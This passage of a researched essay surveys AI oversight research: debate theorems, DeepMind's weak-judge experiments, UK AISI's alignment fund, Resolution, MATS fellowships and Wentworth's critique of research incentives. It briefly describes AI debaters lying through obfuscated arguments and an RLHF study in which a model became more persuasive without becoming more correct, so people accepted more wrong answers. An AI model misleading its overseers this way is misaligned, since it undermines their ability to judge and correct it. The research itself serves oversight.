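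OpenAI still plans to build an automated researcher, but no longer specifically for alignment. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline it set in 2023 for solving the whole alignment problem. It says this general system could also work on safety or alignment, whereas in 2023 alignment was the reason for building an automated researcher.

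## Debate theory at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Google DeepMind had frontier models and far more chips than any university, but three of its oversight researchers published a paper of theorems in November 2023, four months after OpenAI announced Superalignment. Their work doesn't fit a division in which companies do experiments and nonprofits do theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aimed to remove the least realistic assumption in the 2018 case for debate. Irving had joined Google DeepMind in 2019.

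The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of steps the honest debater needs to win might grow exponentially with the length of the question, which would be too many for any real model to carry out. So the theorem left open whether a liar would have the advantage when both sides had limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a debate that the honest side could win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem.

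### What the 2023 paper proved

One example is a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read each draft closely during training would be far too expensive.

The mathematical model represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. The debaters can consult it too, but in practice they use their training to predict what a person would say. Only the judge asks a real person, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

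The paper sets different limits for each participant:

- The honest debater must finish in polynomial time.
- The dishonest debater can compute for as long as it likes.
- The judge can ask a person only a fixed number of questions, however long the contract is.

In outline, one debater sets out all the reasoning behind the contract, and the other names a step it says is wrong. The judge asks a person about that step, so the person reads only a few sentences. An honest opponent can find the bad step in flawed reasoning by working through it, but a liar has no bad step to point to if the reasoning is sound.

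The first theorem covers any problem that a computer with access to the oracle can solve in T steps using S units of memory. Apart from constant factors, the debate requires:

- honest debater: T log T steps
- judge: S log T steps
- person: a fixed number of questions

Suppose T is a million and S is a thousand. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the honest debater needs about 20 million steps and the judge about 20,000, each multiplied by a constant. If the problem were a thousand times longer, the debaters would have much more work to do, but the person would not.

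This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. In a second set of theorems, each answer is partly random, and the honest side wins with a probability safely above one half. Running the debate several times and taking the majority result makes mistakes rarer. Further theorems cover models that must find a solution themselves and then argue for it in ordinary language. The researchers also wrote the main theorem about random answers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

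The paper also explains why a debate needs two sides. Complexity theorists had long known that one powerful prover can convince a weak judge of very hard facts. But the known methods require an exact definition of the task, and nobody can write out human judgement as code. It has to be treated as a black box, and some of the most famous theorems in the field are false for calculations that include one. Adding a second prover with a reason to expose the first gets around this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and studies efficient protocols for such calculations.

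The main limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. A model defending a large program would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail for a patient expert to check. The theorem greatly reduces the human's work, but it doesn't resolve Barnes and Christiano's objection that many important arguments would be too long to write out.

### A debater who only has to estimate

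A debate takes much less work if the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. This also allows obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues kept the splitting but changed the opponent's task.

Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, which she may split again. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

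In the RSA-2048 example, the liar made two claims about the number's factors, and an honest opponent could not say which was false without factoring the number. Under the new rules, Bob can give both claims low probabilities. To beat him, Alice would have to show that one of those probabilities is too low, and she can't factor the number either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computing than she does. The proof builds Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself. This requires her strategy to be fixed, so in the theorem she moves first and Bob responds.

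The rules make an honest prover's work harder, because Bob can also defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting many of its steps. Suppose an argument has 50 necessary steps, and Bob gives each a 98% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 36% chance of being right. At 99.9% per step, it would have a 95% chance. Alice may know that every step is true and still be unable to show that 98% is too low.

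The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument that a program works might be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, since doubt about one test would matter little, but a long chain of deductions might not be. The prover needs only one stable argument, but for some true claims she may be unable to find one in reasonable time, and the protocol will reject those claims.

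Even when an argument is unstable, an honest Bob still wins on average against false claims, so a lack of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also defend the stability condition as reasonable, since people's judgements are imprecise and an argument that depends on their exact values is suspect. But this doesn't show how many important questions have stable arguments, which a proof can't establish.

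The table compares the three versions of debate.

| Version | Computing the honest side needs | What the debaters write out | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited | Only the disputed part | The honest side can always find the flaw |
| 2023 | A little more than solving the problem | The whole argument | A person could check all of it, given enough time |
| 2025 | Comparable to the opponent's | Only the disputed part | The prover has a stable argument |

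Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at Google DeepMind when they did the later work, and Irving was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The July 2026 version adds three authors: Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin. They found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability incorrectly.

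None of this work required access to a model. A debater in these theorems is an idealised computer with a time limit, so the researchers had nothing to measure on a frontier model. Three university theorists could therefore correct work from a leading AI company and a government institute.

### Five million calls to a model

Google DeepMind was also running experiments on debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether weak models could judge stronger ones. All 11 authors worked at the company, including Brown-Cohen, who published both theory and experiments on debate within eight months.

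In the university experiments, the judges' only disadvantage was usually that they could not see the story being debated. Kenton and colleagues also wanted judges who were less able than the debaters. They used nine sets of two-answer questions. Three gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with no hidden text, and one combined pictures with words. Gemini Pro 1.5 did most of the debating, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

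Debate beat consultancy, the single-adviser arrangement from the NYU study, on every kind of task. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the judge could not see the text, but it did no better than letting the judge read it. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none over answering alone.

The team also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. Judges then believed the adviser about equally often whether the chosen answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. When a debater chose the answer and faced an opponent, judges were slightly worse at recognising right answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

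Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic. They suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions directly rather than to assess arguments. The team also had not trained any debaters to win, and the theorems guarantee accurate judgements only after such training is complete. The experiment therefore did not directly test the theory, and its weak results do not count against the proofs.

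Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million calls to language models for 1,152 questions, or more than 4,000 calls per question, because they repeated each question with different judges, rules and settings. At an assumed cent per call, this would cost $50,000. A university group would have needed a grant to run the experiment, but not a position at Google, because the experiment only queried models. Training Gemini to debate would have required access that only Google could offer. The team left that for later because they thought it sensible to check first how debate worked without training.

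Google DeepMind's resources therefore made the larger experiment easier, but they did not determine which kind of work its researchers did. A company that can pay for 5 million model calls can also afford a few theorists, whereas ARC had to raise money for each new one. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, which excludes most of the cost of projects such as Gemini.

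### What Google DeepMind lets its researchers publish

Researchers at a company also need permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

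Google DeepMind replied that under the rules, researchers learned early on what they could publish and so wasted less effort. It also said it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*.

The evidence that these rules affected safety research is indirect. In Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Oversight experiments can easily produce either kind of result, because they measure where models fail and often compare models from different companies.

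But Google DeepMind still published plenty of safety work. Arb Research lists 14 examples from 2025, including negative results for sparse autoencoders, a technique for interpreting what happens inside a network. The company's researchers then made the technique a lower priority. The paper on prover-estimator debate appeared two months after the Financial Times report. However, the list can't show what work the company stopped.

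If the rules did influence oversight research, they probably favoured theory. A theorem about idealised debaters does not make Gemini look bad or help a competitor build a product, so managers have little reason to delay it. An ambitious researcher at a company might therefore choose proofs partly because they are easier to publish. Nobody has reported a case of this, but it would run counter to the simple view that companies favour experiments.

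### Irving goes to government

Britain established AISI in November 2023, the same month the paper on doubly-efficient debate appeared. Irving later left Google DeepMind to become AISI's chief scientist. AISI offers lower salaries than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so higher pay is unlikely to explain the move.

AISI did have access to frontier models. It tests them before release, and it tells prospective staff that they will have substantial computing resources and priority access to the best models. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

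The government had several reasons to pay for theory. Irving said in July 2025 that alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with progress in AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI also warned that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones, which is the theorists' usual reason for wanting guarantees. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. A public fund would also add less if it repeated what companies were already doing.

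In the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers emphasised other benefits, presenting alignment as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI, and as proof of British leadership in research. Those are reasons to fund alignment, but they apply equally to theory and experiments.

The preference for theory probably came from AISI's researchers. The institute acknowledged that its agenda was most detailed in areas where its own teams and their collaborators had worked, and that many of its alignment questions were therefore about scalable oversight and debate. Irving had been working on debate since 2018, and his appointment gave him some influence over public money for a method he believed in. Researchers' conviction explains this more easily than a shortage of models does. Theory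 also suited AISI's position, because its grantees could prove theorems even if the companies stopped cooperating.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched its fund for outside researchers, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million). For comparison, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

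The call for proposals listed its disciplines from the most theoretical to the most empirical. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first, followed by computational complexity, economics and game theory, and probabilistic methods. The call also invited cognitive scientists to apply. Projects had to address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, or how to design systems that do not attempt such things.

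Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grantees could also receive cloud computing, credits for querying models, and regular advice from AISI's researchers. The institute said the computing would allow experiments that a typical academic could not run. The institute did not offer the right to retrain a company's frontier model, so the support was much more useful for research that used open models or relied on queries.

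UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that its alignment research fund had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

AISI described three of the projects:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. One question is what changes when a system's designers can choose what it remembers.
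- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. They plan to test whether this makes it easier to steer a model towards safer behaviour.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.

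Although its agenda began with proofs, the fund supported a mixture of theory and experiment, and none of these projects is pure complexity theory. The Stanford project starts from a mathematical result but also needs large training runs, and LawZero is building a system.

In February the government promised a second round of grants for that summer. Irving and colleagues from the team that ran the fund later announced that they were leaving to start a nonprofit. By August, AISI had said on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI did not give a reason for the change, but the departures may have contributed to it.

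### Whether company money steers the theory

OpenAI gave the fund £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft joined at the same time, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had supported the fund from the start. The announcements don't include separate figures for those three. Google is not a backer, although one of the fund's seven advisers works at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and would pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this for the first round, since AISI had published its agenda seven months before OpenAI's contribution was announced. OpenAI therefore probably had little say in which of the 60 projects won. Anthropic and Amazon were already involved when the agenda came out, so the dates do not rule out their influence, though there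 is no evidence that either interfered.

The choice of LawZero also counts against narrow steering by the companies backing the fund, because LawZero wants systems with as little agency as possible, while those companies are selling increasingly independent agents. However, Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. This does not show favouritism, since the advisers guide the fund's direction and separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, but it means that companies are not the only possible source of influence.

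The same is true of the theorists on the board. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped introduce the doubly-efficient proofs that inspired the 2023 debate paper, called approaches that seek provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental". Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, also argued for them, because a solution has to withstand a system that is optimising against it. Both are well qualified to judge such work, but experts tend to value their own field. The board also includes Buck Shlegeris and Zico Kolter, better known for experimental work.

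Company money may affect the balance between theory and experiment more than the choice between theories. OpenAI argued that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including ones that would still matter if today's methods stop working. This division is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI, which can support outside theorists for $7.5 million without letting anyone retrain its models or publish what they find in them. If funders adopt the same division, outsiders will do more theory, and they will seem to have chosen it even when they lacked the access needed for experiments.

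### A large theory organisation

Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It brought together people from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and combine theory with experiments. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want reasons to expect it to be safe, and they don't think the companies' experiments will provide them.

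They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them models, security and information about training. They decided against it partly because they may need to warn the public loudly if they find only obstacles. They also thought that most safety research inside the companies had narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work would push them toward the same approaches. Irving knew this pressure from working at two of those companies, but it can be resisted, since Google DeepMind had let him publish theory.

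Irving has worked on the theory of debate at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI, and it remains part of his plans at Resolution. He stayed interested in the method even though his access to models and his employers' sources of income changed with each move, so conviction explains his choice of method better than access or pay does. He has also worked outside theory, leading the building of language models at Google DeepMind. He thinks the problem of aligning superintelligence can be solved. In an August 2026 debate transcribed by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, he signalled strong disagreement when Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that it was beyond today's human institutions.

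Resolution's theory work will be expensive. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has committed $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much compute Resolution needs. By comparison, ARC spent $1.88 million on theory in 2024. Much of the difference comes from Resolution's plan to have AI models do a large share of the research, including proving theorems and running experiments.

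Resolution expects proofs to help people decide which automated results to trust, since a model can produce many plausible experiments that lead nowhere. But, as at ARC, automation makes theorists depend on the companies' best models, some of which may stay private for long periods. Resolution thinks companies will share those only with organisations that have invested heavily in security, and in some cases may not be free to share them at all.

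## What funders, training programmes and employers reward

Irving had been working on debate for eight years when Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. A new graduate has no such record to show a funder. Whether they want to prove a theorem about debate or run debates between open models, they will probably need a small grant or a place on a training programme before anyone offers them a job. At each step, people who barely know them will judge them by what they have produced so far.

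### Applying for a first grant

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* roughly estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, including policy and training, while the next-largest funder gave $60 million. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research rather than through applications, and its average grant was about $1.8 million. A beginner is more likely to get a first grant from a platform like Manifund, which is open to anyone seeking funding and made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. Coefficient Giving still influences what beginners work on by helping pay for their training and publishing lists of the research it wants.

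In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, explained why a funder might prefer experiments. She was writing in a personal capacity, in the proposal that introduced sandwiching. One of her reasons was that there may be no method that works in the worst case, but there might be one that suits the way models actually learn. Another was that experiments give people practice at the job they will eventually have to do.

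Her other reasons were that funders and reviewers can judge an experimental paper more easily than a conceptual one, that beginners can get better supervision in experimental work, and that a software engineer could retrain for it in six to twelve months. She also considered the chance to impress other machine-learning researchers a real benefit, though she would not have supported the work for that alone.

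Ease of judging is a fair reason for funders to prefer experiments, because a funder that can't tell good theory from bad will waste money on bad theory. But it has little to do with which approach is more likely to solve the oversight problem, so the preference is hard to class as either conviction or a response to incentives.

In online comments in 2022, Cotra went further, saying she expected experiments to make up the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen. She made an exception for ARC, but declared a large conflict of interest because she is married to Christiano. She also found much of the experimental work disappointing, partly because many of the people doing it did not share her view of the problem.

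One critic replied that five years of experiments had mostly made models more capable. Cotra answered that such work builds skills and tools that developers will need later, so the first steps may look dull to anyone hoping for new insight. This defence is reasonable, but if it is right, an experiment's value is almost as hard to judge in the short run as a theorem's.

Open Philanthropy's own call for proposals is better evidence of what it would pay for. In early 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas. The funder marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others. Four of the 21 clearly invite theoretical or conceptual work:

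- **Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals** was a favourite. ARC works on this problem.
- **Theory of inductive biases**, which asks why training leads a model to generalise in one way rather than another, had no special mark.
- **Conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI** faced a high bar.
- **Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence** also faced a high bar.

The other seven favourites were mainly experimental. Even so, Open Philanthropy wrote that safety methods for superhuman AI seemed to require fundamental research towards a more principled theory. It also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well. A funder can therefore want more theory and still turn down most theoretical proposals, because its staff are less sure which ones are good.

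The experimenter in the example could have applied to Open Philanthropy under one of its favourite areas, testing ways to constrain and monitor AI. The call mentioned debate under that heading. A theorem about debate did not clearly fit any listed area, though Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some work outside the list. A few months later, the UK's Alignment Project invited complexity theorists to apply, so the theorist's chances depended heavily on which funder was taking applications.

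The list does not show how Open Philanthropy divided the money, and one large theory grant can outweigh dozens of small experimental ones. Open Philanthropy later committed to Resolution four times what had been budgeted for the whole 2025 call. But that money went to people with long track records, and a beginner would benefit mainly by getting a job at Resolution.

### Three or four months to show a result

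MATS, the programme that supported some of the work on Khan and colleagues' debate study, places new researchers with experienced mentors. Anthropic runs a similar programme. The table compares the terms MATS announced for winter 2027 with those Anthropic offered its 2026 safety fellows.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | Four months, with a possible extension |
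| Stipend | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month |
| Compute | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | About $15,000 a month |
| Research | Seven tracks, one of them for theory | Empirical projects |
| Output | A paper, report, tool or other finished piece of work | Something public, such as a paper |

At the $2 to $4 an hour assumed earlier, either compute budget would be enough to rent between five and eleven A100s around the clock, more than the four chips a typical academic can use. In summer 2026, MATS offered fellows $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks. The limit for winter 2027 is four times as high, while the stipend rose by 28%. The extra compute money is worth most to experimenters, though theorists who use AI to help with proofs may benefit too.

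Anthropic's programme is open only to people willing to do experiments. Applicants must be fluent in Python and able to implement ideas quickly. They do not need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice to students about the January 2027 cohort. Potential mentors for 2026 included Leike, Bowman, Burns, Marks and Perez, who between them led or supervised many of the experiments described so far. Over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, and over 40% received full-time job offers from Anthropic.

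No theory organisation can offer anything on that scale. ARC takes MATS fellows, but it has only five full-time researchers. ARC's stream is part of a theory track that also covers the mathematics of trust between agents and the welfare of AI systems. MATS thinks experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems in AI safety, and it looks for fellows who can work on questions where part of the task is finding the right formal statement. It acknowledges that theory usually takes longer, but still expects fellows to finish something concrete by the end of the programme.

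The twelve-week deadline suits experimenters better than theorists. An experimenter can choose a model and a set of questions in the first two weeks, run a small debate in the third, and spend the rest of the time improving it. An experiment that can't be finished in time can often be cut down to a smaller one. If debate doesn't help the judge, that is still a finding, and the experimenter can chart it on the poster that MATS fellows present at the end. A theorist's unfinished proof usually proves nothing, and the theorist may spend all twelve weeks discovering that a conjecture is false or needs a different definition. This may be a real advance, but a funder will find it hard to distinguish from no progress.

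Short fellowships also discourage slow experiments, such as the debates between people that took Michael and colleagues nearly a year. Some theory is quick, and university theorists explained part of the weak-to-strong result within five months of its publication. A fellow who needs more time can apply for the extension, and MATS accepted about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts, according to its *Autumn 2026*. But a theorist must first show strong research potential during the main programme, when they may not yet have a theorem.

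MATS also judges its scholars over a fairly short period. In winter 2023–24, it asked mentors what their scholars could achieve within a year. They thought 77% could write a paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team, and 16% could found an organisation. A theorist who joined ARC's work on heuristic estimators at the start could have been doing well and still had few visible results after a year.

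### Who gets in

About 2,200 people applied for MATS 10.0, one of the programme's recent rounds, and about 120 received offers, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of its admissions. Language models graded applications to the empirical track. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, another analysis in the series, gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

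Machine-learning engineering makes up 50% of the mark for technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Mathematics therefore counts for 7% of the total, and the two kinds of engineering together count for 28%. The formula also cuts the mark for research skills to 60% of its value if the applicant's experience is far from the work on offer, so a mathematician from a distant field rated 80 out of 100 for research would get 24 points towards the total instead of 40.

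These weights make sense for choosing people who must run experiments within a few weeks. But they also give a mathematician who would happily try experiments a reason to apply for theory instead. Selecting by skill can therefore keep people in the style of research they were trained for, even when they have no strong belief about which style works better.

Published papers reflect several such choices. Of the first 15 papers MATS lists from its summer 2024 cohort of about 90 scholars, 14 include experiments. The other presents a formal model of how AI agents reason about one another's beliefs. Some of the 14 also contain a good deal of theory, including one that turns an explanation of a small network into a proof about its accuracy.

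In one of these experiments, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a central worry about RLHF by giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. So a project that suits a fellowship can also address a problem that theorists take seriously.

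The count of 14 out of 15 doesn't explain why theory is so rare on the list. Few fellows may have wanted to do it, few mentors may have offered it, or the theorists may have started projects that never became papers. Counting the researchers in each style would have the same weakness, because funders' choices and researchers' preferences can produce the same numbers. As an invented example, suppose 50 newcomers choose each style, and after each fellowship funders renew only those with a finished result. If 80% of the experimenters and 30% of the theorists have one each time, 32 experimenters and four or five theorists remain after two rounds. That is about seven experimenters for every theorist, a ratio that could also arise if most newcomers had preferred experiments from the start.

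### What employers want

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior people in the field on behalf of MATS. They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Christiano, develop new ideas that link theory with experiments. Iterators, such as Perez, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers mainly manage people and projects.

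AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators because their safety teams had a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations also wanted Iterators, since most existed to pursue a founder's idea and had little use for someone with a different one. Academics valued Connectors more than the others did. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new ones. As yams and colleagues recall, many interviewees asked for something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors".

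Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so they are not purely theorists. Openings for pure theorists were probably even rarer. yams and colleagues believed that current AI methods dominated jobs and funding, leaving few opportunities for theoretical work not closely tied to those methods.

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection because people with new ideas often have to found their own organisations, so low demand from employers doesn't show that new ideas have little value. Low demand does make life harder for a graduate who needs a salary before anyone will fund an organisation.

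MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews. MATS reported that technical employers still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. If they are right, employers may begin to reward some of theorists' skills. The interviewees were predicting their own future needs, though, and MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

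The later interviews also show why fellowships matter so much. Employers have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they want people who need little help. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than a degree, an interview or even a publication. After a three-month project, they often couldn't tell whether a fellow could work independently. Even so, some wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. The theorist would find it very hard to prove anything worth showing in a month.

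Companies also have safety jobs that people cannot fully prepare for elsewhere. Someone who builds a safety method into a product has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and can only learn to do this on the company's own systems. Companies often fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. For these jobs, access to a company's systems shapes people's skills and, through those skills, their chances of being hired.

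### The streetlight argument

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that such rewards have led most of the field astray. He compares researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because he can see there. The core of the argument has four premises:

1. Some alignment problems are much easier to make progress on than others.
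2. People can see whether a project is making progress, but they can hardly measure how much it improves humanity's chances of survival.
3. Researchers therefore tend to continue projects that show progress, and funders tend to keep paying for them.
4. The problems most likely to decide whether people survive superintelligent AI are among the hard ones.

The first three premises imply that the field will fill up with people working on easier problems, whether or not those problems matter. The fourth premise is needed to conclude that this is a mistake. Wentworth mostly assumes the fourth premise, and he accepts that under his selection model alone, the easier work could be the right work.

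In his example, a new researcher called Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob, who is also new, spends a few months on debate, produces some small results, and continues with his funders' support. Neither acts dishonestly, and Bob may sincerely believe in debate.

Selection differs from the incentive explanation applied to individual careers so far, because nobody has to change their method for money. Researchers can all act on their sincere views, and the people who pay them still decide which of those views last. Wentworth applies the same reasoning to AI companies, with the example of a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI, meets two sincere safety thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one whose views seem more compatible with building it.

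The evidence from grants, fellowships and hiring supports the second and third premises fairly well, at least for beginners. Established researchers such as Christiano and Irving have had more freedom.

However, debate is a poor example of an easy problem, because Bob could have produced his small results and then run into obfuscated arguments, which theorists were still trying to overcome in 2025. Alice's story is more convincing. ARC's theorists have worked on the problem behind ELK for years without solving it, so a beginner without secure funding might sensibly have left.

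Experimenters and theorists can each work on easy or hard problems. Wentworth recognises that theorists are not the only people who make progress on hard ones, and theorists can also choose problems because they are tractable. For example, it is convenient to prove theorems about an idealised debater with a time limit, but nobody yet knows how closely trained models will resemble one.

The fourth premise depends partly on what happens before superintelligence. Leike's plan is for each generation of models to help align the next. If it works, researchers should solve the easier problems first. If it fails because assistants that look aligned can't do the difficult part, Wentworth's criticism will have been right. The results so far don't show which will happen, because automated researchers have done best on problems with quick and reliable scores, which Wentworth argues people already prefer.

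Wentworth also claims that newcomers flinch when they first see how hard the central problem is. His third researcher, Carol, wonders how to tell whether a model is honest when its sensors can't be trusted. She sees no way to begin, so she turns to something easier and then finds a reason why it is useful. He thinks anyone who flinches will always find such a reason, which makes the claim very hard to test by asking people. He cites a workshop in which participants planning solutions to a puzzle game kept adding convenient assumptions, but that is weak evidence about a whole field. The interviews provide some evidence against his claim. In 2024 many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, so many newcomers did want to develop new ideas, but employers had few jobs for them.

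He blames the recruiting system for the rest. He argues that student clubs bring in typical science and engineering undergraduates, while the hard problems require roughly the technical knowledge of a physics PhD. He would recruit people with that knowledge and let them form a largely separate community. His evidence is mostly his own experience of which people can see how to approach the problems. ARC has recruited from physics and mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether he is right, because its agenda is already mathematical.

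### Errors, status and insularity

Convenience aside, defenders of experiments have reason to reward visible progress because people easily make mistakes in long chains of abstract reasoning, and an experiment can expose an error that everyone involved has missed. In the weak-to-strong experiments, for example, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which theorists worried about imitation might not have expected. Theorists can also catch errors, as they did in a draft of the prover-estimator theorem, but a proof can't show whether its assumptions describe a real model.

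Experimenters can still misjudge which results deserve attention. For years, many machine-learning researchers dismissed simply making language models larger because it seemed unoriginal. Some of the most important work received little notice at first, so popularity was a bad guide to importance even in a field with plenty of feedback.

Theory can also bring status. According to yams and colleagues, people in AI safety seemed to treat a complete account of how advanced AI could cause disaster as a mark of high status, although such accounts are very hard to make accurate and often can't be tested yet. This may help explain why so many applicants wanted to be Connectors when so few employers were hiring them, since status within a small community can attract newcomers who have not yet had to find a salary.

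The complaints have also changed direction. In 2022 one critic contrasted experiment-driven academic machine learning with a safety movement so dominated by theory that its members doubted experiments could teach them much before it was too late. Two years later Wentworth complained that easy and mostly practical work had come to dominate. The two critics were looking at different parts of the field and judging it by different standards, but the contrast fits with experimental work growing rapidly once good language models became widely available.

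Academics have another reason to find the field insular. The academics yams and colleagues interviewed valued research that connected today's models with older ideas in AI, while companies and small safety organisations cared mainly about the current kind of model. Employers now give little weight to a professor's standard letter, because professors routinely call their students brilliant, and prefer a recommendation from a safety researcher they know. This is understandable when one bad hire can use up a scarce supervisor's time, but a good mathematician or engineer from outside the field may therefore need a fellowship to meet someone whose recommendation counts.

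The same people can pass on their tastes to the next group. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows learn to assess grants under the staff of Coefficient Giving, which also helps fund MATS. Fellows may also draft part of a future call for proposals. The stream encourages them to look for neglected research, which could broaden the funder's interests, but mentors guide what they write. Wentworth's separate community of physicists might avoid adopting these tastes, though it would risk becoming just as insular.

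### Wanting to do theory and being able to

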